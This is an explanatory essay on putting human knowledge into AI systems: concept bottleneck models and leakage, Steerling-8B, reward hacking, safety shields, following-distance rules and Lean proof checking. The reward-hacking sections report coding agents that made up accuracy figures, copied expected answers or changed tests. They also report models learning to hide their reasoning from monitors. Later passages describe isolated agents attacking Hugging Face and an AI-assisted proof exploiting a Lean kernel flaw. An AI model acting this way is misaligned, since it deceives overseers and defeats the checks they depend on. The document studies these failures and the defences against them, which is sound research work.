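In the driving example, engineers wrote the rule and left the network to learn what "pedestrian" meant. With a concept bottleneck model, people instead label the concepts in the training data, and the model learns how the decision depends on them. Labels make reasoning shortcuts less likely, but a concept's score can still contain information that its name does not cover.

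### Bone spurs and wing colours

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older design using modern networks. A concept predictor scores each named concept, and a label predictor makes the decision from those scores alone. They trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

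The design is attractive for oversight because people can read the model's concepts and correct them. A radiologist might see that the model has reported a bone spur, recognise that it is only a flaw in the image, set the bone spur score to zero and watch the grade change. Such a correction is called an intervention. An ordinary network has no concept scores to correct. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird attributes from inside one, they got 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

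They trained the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The architecture forces every decision to go through the concept scores. But only the concept loss trains each score to measure the concept it is named after, and joint training balances that loss against the task loss, so the match isn't guaranteed.

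In the original tests, Koh and colleagues simulated a human expert by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, because its label predictor had been trained on true concepts. One joint model with a low λ got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts. No radiologists took part, and for the bird tests they assumed people never misidentify an attribute.

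The bottleneck also helped when the test images differed from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The bottleneck models misidentified 48–50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the concept predictor had been trained on that attribute against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on which concepts are used and on what changes between training and testing.

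### How a "yes" can carry a second message

Suppose two species have the same listed attributes, including black wings. The true concepts cannot tell them apart, so an honest label predictor has to guess. Joint training can get around this:

1. The concept predictor gives "black wings" a score of 0.51 for one species and 0.58 for the other.
2. A person reads both scores as "yes", and both count as correct.
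3. The label predictor learns that 0.51 means the first species and 0.58 the second.

Researchers call this leakage, and training favours it. With the usual concept loss, a score of 0.51 for a concept that is present adds −log 0.51, or about 0.67. Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight λ of 0.01 for birds, which reduces that to 0.007. If the score lets the model tell apart two equally likely species, the label loss falls by up to log 2, or 0.69, about a hundred times as much as the concept loss adds.

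Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage by giving knee models only one of the ten concepts at a time. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, barely worse than their 0.42 with all ten, while a predictor given the true value of the single concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models' single score clearly carried much more information than the concept. Independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the predictor given the true concept, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice.

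However, separate training does not stop leakage completely. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a label predictor to use its scores to tell odd digits from even ones. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concepts were useless and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "is a 4", for example, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance partly reveals which other digit it is.

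Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the correct label was "yes" if at least two of them were. They named only two of the concepts for the model. Those two settle the label when they agree but leave "yes" and "no" equally likely when they disagree, so they allow at most 75% accuracy. Joint models exceeded 90% because each of the two concept scores had picked up information about the missing concept.

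### Corrections that delete information

Because of leakage, even an accurate correction to a concept can make the model's decision worse. When a person changes 0.58 to 1, they erase the extra information encoded in 0.58, and the label predictor receives a value it may never have seen in training. This is probably what happened to Koh and colleagues' low-λ model.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared three models on a small task with two concepts. Corrections steadily improved the model that used 0/1 concepts, while the models with more leakage responded worse. Parisini and colleagues point out that if corrections make a model worse, it has leakage, but a model that responds well may have leakage too.

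A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, so in their medical example, a score named "grade" may also carry information about stage. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

### Accuracy against faithful names

Koh and colleagues' results for birds show what each design costs:

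| Design | Accuracy | Effect of correcting concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | Not possible |
| Joint, using raw scores | 80.1% | No improvement |
| Joint, using scores squeezed between 0 and 1 | 77.6% | Improvement |
| Sequential | 75.7% | Improvement |
| Independent | 76.0% | Largest improvement |

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.51 and 0.58. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that combining these rounded, or "hard", concepts with independent training lowers performance, because the model's two parts cannot adapt to each other.

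Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues say they cannot, but count only information beyond what the true concept labels contain. Mahinpei and colleagues worry about any information that the people who chose the concepts did not intend to include. They split images of digits using 100 random, meaningless yes-or-no rules. The hard answers were enough to distinguish odd from even digits 78% of the time, and the soft scores were enough 92% of the time. So a long list of hard concepts may still give the label predictor more information than the concepts' names suggest.

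Another option is to add an unnamed channel that carries whatever information the concepts miss. Koh and colleagues warned that such a channel might duplicate a named concept, so that correcting the concept would no longer correct the decision. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise concludes that the channel improves accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

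*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this trade-off is avoidable and that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed outputs identified 73.3%, recognised the named concepts about as well, and improved more when corrected.

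Corrections helped this model because of how it was trained. Espinosa Zarlenga repeatedly inserted the true concepts during training and penalised the model if it still got the label wrong, which taught the label predictor to use those concepts. On average, 4.3 of the model's five most important inputs for each species then matched the independent model's. Without this training, the average was 2.0 and corrections did not help.

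This is good evidence that a leaky model can be corrected, but weaker evidence that people can understand one. The unnamed outputs probably produced most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and someone reading the 22 concepts would not see what those outputs contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and make many more mistakes.

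### Thirty-three thousand concepts in a language model

No list of concepts can cover everything people write about, so a language model with a bottleneck needs an unnamed channel even more than a bird classifier does. The company Guide Labs released such a model in February 2026 and introduced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe it in detail in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It has about eight billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in blocks instead of always writing one word after another.

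A language model normally computes a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text, and a final layer turns h into a score for every possible token (a word or part of one). Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of about 33,000 named concepts, u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model discovers in training, and ε is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so the score for token y splits exactly in the same way:

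score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the final layer's list of weights for that token. To teach the model the named concepts, Guide Labs built software that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text.

On average, the concepts account for 87.6% of a token's score, measured by the absolute size of the three terms. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share that passes through named concepts is lower, possibly far lower. A model that relied mostly on named concepts would be far easier to oversee than one that relied mostly on unnamed concepts, but both could get the same figure.

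The remainder, ε, is also hard to eliminate. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model changed scores on several benchmarks only slightly. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without ε, the model lost so much ability that they kept ε.

The exact sum does not rule out leakage either. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculation of its influence would be right, but its name would leave out gender. They discourage overlap by feeding in the true concepts for part of training and by penalising linear dependence between k and u. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that a linear remedy may not be enough. When they tested a design that removes correlations between concepts, they could still predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to the others.

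### Does the cost shrink with scale?

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, average 57.8%, with individual averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. They used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and their data and designs differ, so the gap does not measure how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to other causes, including too little mathematics and code in its main training data.

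Their smaller models allow a better comparison, because both ordinary language models and diffusion models were trained with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computation. Adding concepts raised the scaling exponent from 0.060 to 0.070 in the ordinary models and from 0.053 to 0.072 in the diffusion models. So within this range, the accuracy lost by adding concepts shrinks as computation increases.

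Much of this improvement comes from the concept module being a smaller share of larger models. The list of concepts is equally long in every model, so the module takes up 89% of a model with ten million parameters, leaving little room for anything else, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The rapid improvement did not continue. Extending the power law for diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off predicted 2.61, which was closer.

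Madsen and colleagues describe the performance penalty from using concepts as a small, fixed offset. There is no sign that it grows, but their fits are too uncertain to show how large it is at eight billion parameters. In those fits, the loss of diffusion models without concepts never falls below 2.66, however much computation they use. Taken literally, this means a concept model of Steerling-8B's size should beat any model without concepts, which is hard to believe. Training the same eight-billion-parameter model without the concept module would show the size of the penalty much more clearly.

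The concepts became easier to interpret as training budgets grew. Models recognized named concepts better, separated them more clearly from unnamed ones, and promoted words that better matched each concept's name. Another language model rated this match in Steerling-8B at an average of 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Steering by concept

Steering means strengthening or weakening a concept while the model writes. In Steerling-8B each concept has its own direction, a fixed list of numbers that the model uses in its predictions, so engineers do not have to estimate one afterwards. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts, with a language model judging whether the concept appeared in the text and whether the text was well written:

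| Method | Concept present (0–2) | Quality (0–2) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows show the model after its main training, and the last shows it after a shorter second stage. Before the second stage, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never encountering steering in training. Espinosa Zarlenga's models similarly needed practice with corrections. The second stage included practice with steering, which then scored about as well overall as prompting had before that stage. The built-in concepts gave engineers stronger control over the topic than a prompt did, but the writing was worse.

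Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, because their weights pointed the opposite way. To weaken a concept, Steerling-8B therefore lowers the likelihood of only the words that the concept promotes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using this method for safety. Engineers would find the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for explosives, and suppress them without retraining the model.

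Researchers can also add named concepts to a finished model. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) started with sparse autoencoders, tools that search a trained network for separate features. In models that handle both images and text, most features were hard to interpret, hard to steer or both, and concepts that users wanted were often missing. Replacing the least useful features with named concepts improved interpretability by 32% and steerability by 14.5%, in tests that also included image generation.

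Changing the topic of a text is easier than correcting a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested replacing Steerling-8B's predicted concept strengths with chosen values, the kind of intervention Koh and colleagues had in mind. The study also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model. It concluded that such methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the models represent the relevant information almost perfectly.

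## Reinforcement learning: hand-written rewards and hand-written limits

While a concept bottleneck lets people choose what a model's decisions should depend on, reinforcement learning lets them choose what a system should achieve and leaves it to discover how. The system, called an agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Through trial and error, it learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time.

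Designers can put their knowledge into the reward or into a limit on the agent's actions. A driving agent might earn reward for short journeys and lose some for harsh braking. Designers might also set a limit that prevents it from following another car too closely, however much reward that would bring.

### Nine flawed rewards

Designers often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something close to it. An agent that earns a high reward without achieving the intended goal is reward hacking.

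Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether the problem gets worse as agents become more capable. They trained agents on a flawed proxy and then scored them on the true reward. The agents worked in four simulated environments:

- On a highway, the agent controls some of the cars, while the others follow a standard model of human driving.
- In an epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of COVID restrictions each day.
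- For a patient with type 1 diabetes, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, while others measured a different quantity or measured the right one in too few places. Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

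| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Larger agents did worse on the true reward | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Highway | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Speed measured only near the on-ramp | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
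| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed. Small agents merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the on-ramp and never merged. In a made-up example, 20 cars travel at 20 m/s if one of them merges. If that car stays on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 25 m/s and the average speed rises to 23.75 m/s. But if the journey is one kilometre and the stopped car waits ten minutes before setting off, the average commute rises from 50 to 70 seconds.

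Pan and colleagues tried three other ways of making agents more capable. In Riverraid, longer training at first improved both the proxy and true rewards but then lowered the true reward, even though larger networks had done no harm with the same flawed proxy. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic agent better information, tended to reduce the true reward slightly.

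Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger diabetes agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. They did worse only because the true reward was the cost of treatment, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Many doctors would prefer the larger agents. The larger epidemic agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse because the true reward counted the political harm of acting before people could see the danger. The highway results are stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would want a car to wait on the ramp indefinitely.

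Two ordinary precautions would not have caught these failures reliably. Checking that the proxy usually rises and falls with the true reward would have missed most of the cases where agents hacked it, because the proxy passed that test. Testing small agents and extrapolating fails when behaviour changes suddenly. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Depending on the task, the detectors rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 45% to 89% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

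### Language-model agents and their tests

The agents in that study were tiny by current standards and could not have understood an explanation of what their designers wanted. Language models can understand such an explanation, so it was reasonable to hope that they would cheat less.

Developers often train coding agents with automated tests, which contain people's knowledge of what a correct program does. The agent earns its reward if its program passes. But it can also pass by copying the expected answers into the program or by changing the tests.

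Training can spread reward hacking to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured reward hacking on programming problems different from those used in training. In one coding model with seven billion parameters, the rate rose from 4% at the start to 41% after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning. In another model, it rose from 3% after the examples to 17% after reinforcement learning.

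*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as cleaning data and then training a predictor on it. Every task had both an honest solution and shortcuts. In one run, an agent noticed that the checker only looked for accuracy figures in the right format, so the agent made up the figures. The harder versions had the same shortcuts, but their honest solutions took more work, with a median of 23 steps instead of 12.

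| Model | Reward hacking, standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although other parts of their later training also differed.

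Cheating rates can fall as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and solved slightly more tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, also found lower rates in newer Claude reasoning models, but no clear trend over time across all developers. They caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the models may now cheat on harder tasks instead. Thaman's results are consistent with this, since all 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, though the increases for the newest Claude models were too small to be significant on their own.

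Gabor and colleagues also found that agents cheated far more often when the tests were wrong. Nine of their 154 problems had faulty tests. Some of these tests rejected correct answers, so copying in the expected answers was sometimes practically the only way to pass. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did this on four of those nine problems but on only one of the other 145.

Results for more recent models are mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several studies. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. On the benchmark ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. In a third study, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

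Even for similar models, the rate of cheating varies widely with the task. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, but Rogero reports that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. A low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence about the rate on another.

In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui tested recent models on 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs, including Linux. Nearly every model looked for an existing solution at least once instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui had removed the solutions beforehand, so the study counts only attempts. The mildest attempts resemble things engineers do for honest reasons. Gui suggests that the models learned to do this in training environments where such searches had succeeded.

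Thaman argues that agents cheat when a shortcut is simpler than the honest solution. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies. More tasks are easy for a more capable model, so it should be less likely to cheat on them, but it also finds more shortcuts, and people give it harder tasks.

### Better instructions or better barriers

Asking models not to cheat has had little effect in some tests. Rogero reprints results from 2025 in which the evaluation group METR varied the instructions for a task. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 80% with the added sentence "Please do not cheat." It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

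Penalties can also backfire. Rogero warns that if developers monitor a model's written reasoning and lower its reward for signs of cheating, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. The penalty is another hand-written term in the reward, and the model can find a way around it too.

Restricting what agents can see and change has worked better. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on one set of tasks as on another. METR's leading explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function in the first set, though those tasks may also have been harder. Thaman protected the files used for scoring, checked intermediate steps and restricted access to other files. The average rate of reward hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of these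 measures limited the agent's actions without changing its goal.

### Shields

A limit is more trustworthy if engineers can prove that it works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how a program can derive such a limit, called a shield, from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

Their main example is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. The agent opens and closes a valve and tries to save energy. The safety rule is that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The model of the environment is that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The program builds the shield as follows:

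1. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the controller chooses the valve position.
2. It finds every state from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever flows the environment chooses.
3. In each of these states, it allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another of them.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and possibly none out. Opening it at 93 litres could therefore bring the level to 99, which is safe, but opening it at 94 could bring it to 100. Similarly, the agent may not close the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before the valve could open again.

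The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice only when that choice is unsafe. Either way, it permits every action that would be safe under every behaviour the model allows. Its guarantee applies from the start of training, when the agent is still acting more or less at random.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulations. A shielded car learned to drive around a block without ever crashing, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car also learned faster. In an Atari submarine game, the shield made no difference to the score, but it prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface.

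One experiment compared a shield with a reward penalty for unsafe moves. A robot had to visit coloured squares in a small grid without hitting walls or staying too long on a bomb. With a large penalty and no shield, the robot still made some unsafe moves and never reached the highest score. With a shield, it made none and reached the highest score.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If a pump pushed 3 litres per second into the tank, more than the model allows, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply at least an approximate model, but argue that no method can avoid this if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

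### A safe following distance

Cars in traffic are harder to model than a water tank, because other drivers make their own decisions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed rules for this setting called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The paper came from Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes formal rules partly because road tests cannot provide enough evidence. Showing that a car causes less than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting the tests again.

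No rule can prevent every accident. A car boxed in on a highway cannot escape if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS instead aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. Its first rule is not to hit the car in front. The minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B.

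Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Metres |
|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time, at its original speed | 15.00 |
| Extra distance from accelerating to 31.5 m/s | 0.38 |
| Rear car's braking distance from 31.5 m/s | 124.03 |
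| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −56.25 |
| Minimum gap | 83.16 |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. A collision can happen only after the gap has become too small, and the required braking then always stops the car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a theorem prover that the rule prevents collisions along a lane.

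The proof depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If that car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres and the minimum gap grows to 94.4 metres. In the worst case, a car following at only 83.16 metres would hit the stopped car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

The rear car cannot know how strong the front car's brakes are. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would be safest, but it would require a gap of at least 139 metres, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) therefore recommends assuming that the front car brakes about as hard as a human driver reasonably would, rather than like a racing car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers. This helps oversight because people can debate a braking figure in public without understanding the network that drives the car.

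The formula also assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that otherwise the cars may collide while both are still moving, even if the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the two braking figures in the example are swapped, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the rear car needs about 2.4 metres because it is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake.

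### Rewards and limits as the learner improves

Training makes an agent better at earning its reward, including in ways its designers did not intend. Pan and colleagues' larger agents raised the average speed in a way the smaller ones had not found. In language models, further training and better-protected tests have sometimes reduced cheating, so greater capability need not make a flawed reward more harmful. But nobody has shown that a reward will remain safe when a more capable agent learns from it.

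The proof behind a limit such as the RSS gap does not depend on how well the agent drives, so engineers do not have to repeat it after retraining the agent. They do have to keep the limit in place, however. When a shield replaces unsafe actions without any penalty, training does not discourage the agent from choosing them, so removing the shield afterward could be dangerous.

The limit also does not improve as the agent does, which is the weakness we would expect from Hoogland's essay in the first section. However skilled the agent becomes, it must stay at least 83 metres behind the car in front. Engineers can shorten the gap by improving the car and updating the formula. For example, if they can guarantee braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum gap falls to about 42 metres.

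A limit also doesn't correct a flawed goal. The car that Pan and colleagues' agent stopped on the on-ramp would satisfy the following-distance rule. The rule also depends on accurate measurements. If a learned vision system misjudges where the front car is, the agent may keep the required distance from the wrong point, much as a neurosymbolic classifier can apply a traffic rule to the wrong concept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with such errors separately, by having at least two independent sensor systems detect each object.

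An oversight in the design of a limit matters more when the agent is more capable. The danger is greater on a computer network than in a water tank, because an agent that can write and run programs has far more possible actions than one that controls a valve. Gui's restrictions held. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Reliable limits are much easier to set in mathematics, where a program can check a finished proof without modeling the outside world.

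## Mathematical proof: from built-in logic to an outside checker

The rules of logic are probably the most certain knowledge that people can build into an AI system. In 2024 the strongest AI systems for mathematics searched for proofs inside software that enforced those rules at every step. By 2026 the strongest systems could reason in ordinary language, and researchers used the rules mainly in a separate program that checked the finished proof.

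### Searching inside a formal system

A formal language for mathematics is precise enough for a program to check whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. Google DeepMind built two systems around such languages.

AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry until it finds nothing new. The engine takes every logical step, and the model suggests new points when the engine gets stuck. Suppose AlphaGeometry has to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The model can suggest adding a point D halfway between B and C. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can conclude that the two angles are equal.

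AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. It used the method of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess. It searched through possible proof steps and received a reward in training only when Lean accepted the proof.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of them and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems then needed two to three days, according to NDTV, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

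### Full marks in ordinary language

A year later, general-purpose models did better without the formal language. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Google DeepMind's Gemini also scored 35 points, working in ordinary language from the official problems to the finished proofs. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on general reasoning. Other entrants kept using Lean, including the start-up Harmonic, which posted formal proofs for five problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

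In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had scored full marks, 42 points, at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. One of the systems was Huawei's assistant, Xiaoyi. The other, described in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), came from Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, and was the lightest of three models in its family.

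| Year | System | Result | Formal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 points | Lean and a geometry engine |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 points | None |
| 2025 | Gemini | 35 points | None announced |
| 2025 | Harmonic's model | Five problems | Lean |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 points | Unspecified tools for evaluating proofs |
| 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi | 42 points | Unspecified tools |

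Both 2026 systems used tools, but there is no public evidence that these included a proof assistant such as Lean. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (Van Weelie, 2026) describes software around Xiaohongshu's model that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate them. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* credits Xiaoyi with "tool collaboration" but names no tools.

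This is close to what Sutton's essay predicts, and it took only a year. Geometry may be an exception. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) describes TongGeometry, which combines a neural network with built-in geometric rules. Its developers say it beat American systems on olympiad geometry in less than half the time and on simpler computers.

However, a person still has to check a proof written in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs in 2025, which is manageable for six contest problems. But a research proof can run to more than a hundred pages, and AI systems can now write such proofs faster than experts can read them. Researchers have therefore brought Lean back as a final check. Researchers at Peking University report that two systems working together settled a conjecture in algebra within 80 hours. Rethlas looks for a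 proof in ordinary language, and Archon rewrites it in Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. Suppose we define a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. A proof that 4 is even then consists of the number 2 and a proof that 4 = 2 + 2, which Lean can confirm by calculation.

General theorems work like functions. A proof that the square of every even number is even takes a number, along with a proof that it is even, and returns a proof that its square is even. If we supply 4 and the proof above that it is even, we get a proof that 16 is even. If we supply 5, Lean rejects the attempt because we have no valid proof that 5 is even.

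Lean does this checking with its kernel, a small program that contains only the rules for building and combining such objects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that all the other software that helps to find a proof can remain untrusted because it must end by producing a proof in the kernel's language. The kernel applies the same test whether the proof comes from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI model trained to deceive, so a more capable prover can find more proofs without changing the standard for accepting them.

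Users still have to make sure that the kernel saw the right theorem and that nothing interfered with it. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each stricter than the last:

1. The editor displays a mark when the kernel has accepted a theorem.
2. A command lists every assumption behind the proof. Lean has three standard ones. Anything else on the list means that the proof has a gap or depends on something extra.
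3. A separate tool runs the stored proof through the kernel again.
4. A tool called Comparator starts from a statement that a person has written in a trusted file. It prepares the submitted proof in an isolated part of the computer, runs it through the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

The fourth check is for proofs that might be deliberately misleading. The manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in this category.

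### Flaws in the checker

This caution is needed more now than in 2024. AlphaProof could only choose steps in a Lean proof, whereas many current provers are general agents that can write and run programs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false result because a proof written with AI assistance exploited a flaw in its kernel.

Lean's developers issued a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw but had a different one, which its developers have also fixed, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes.

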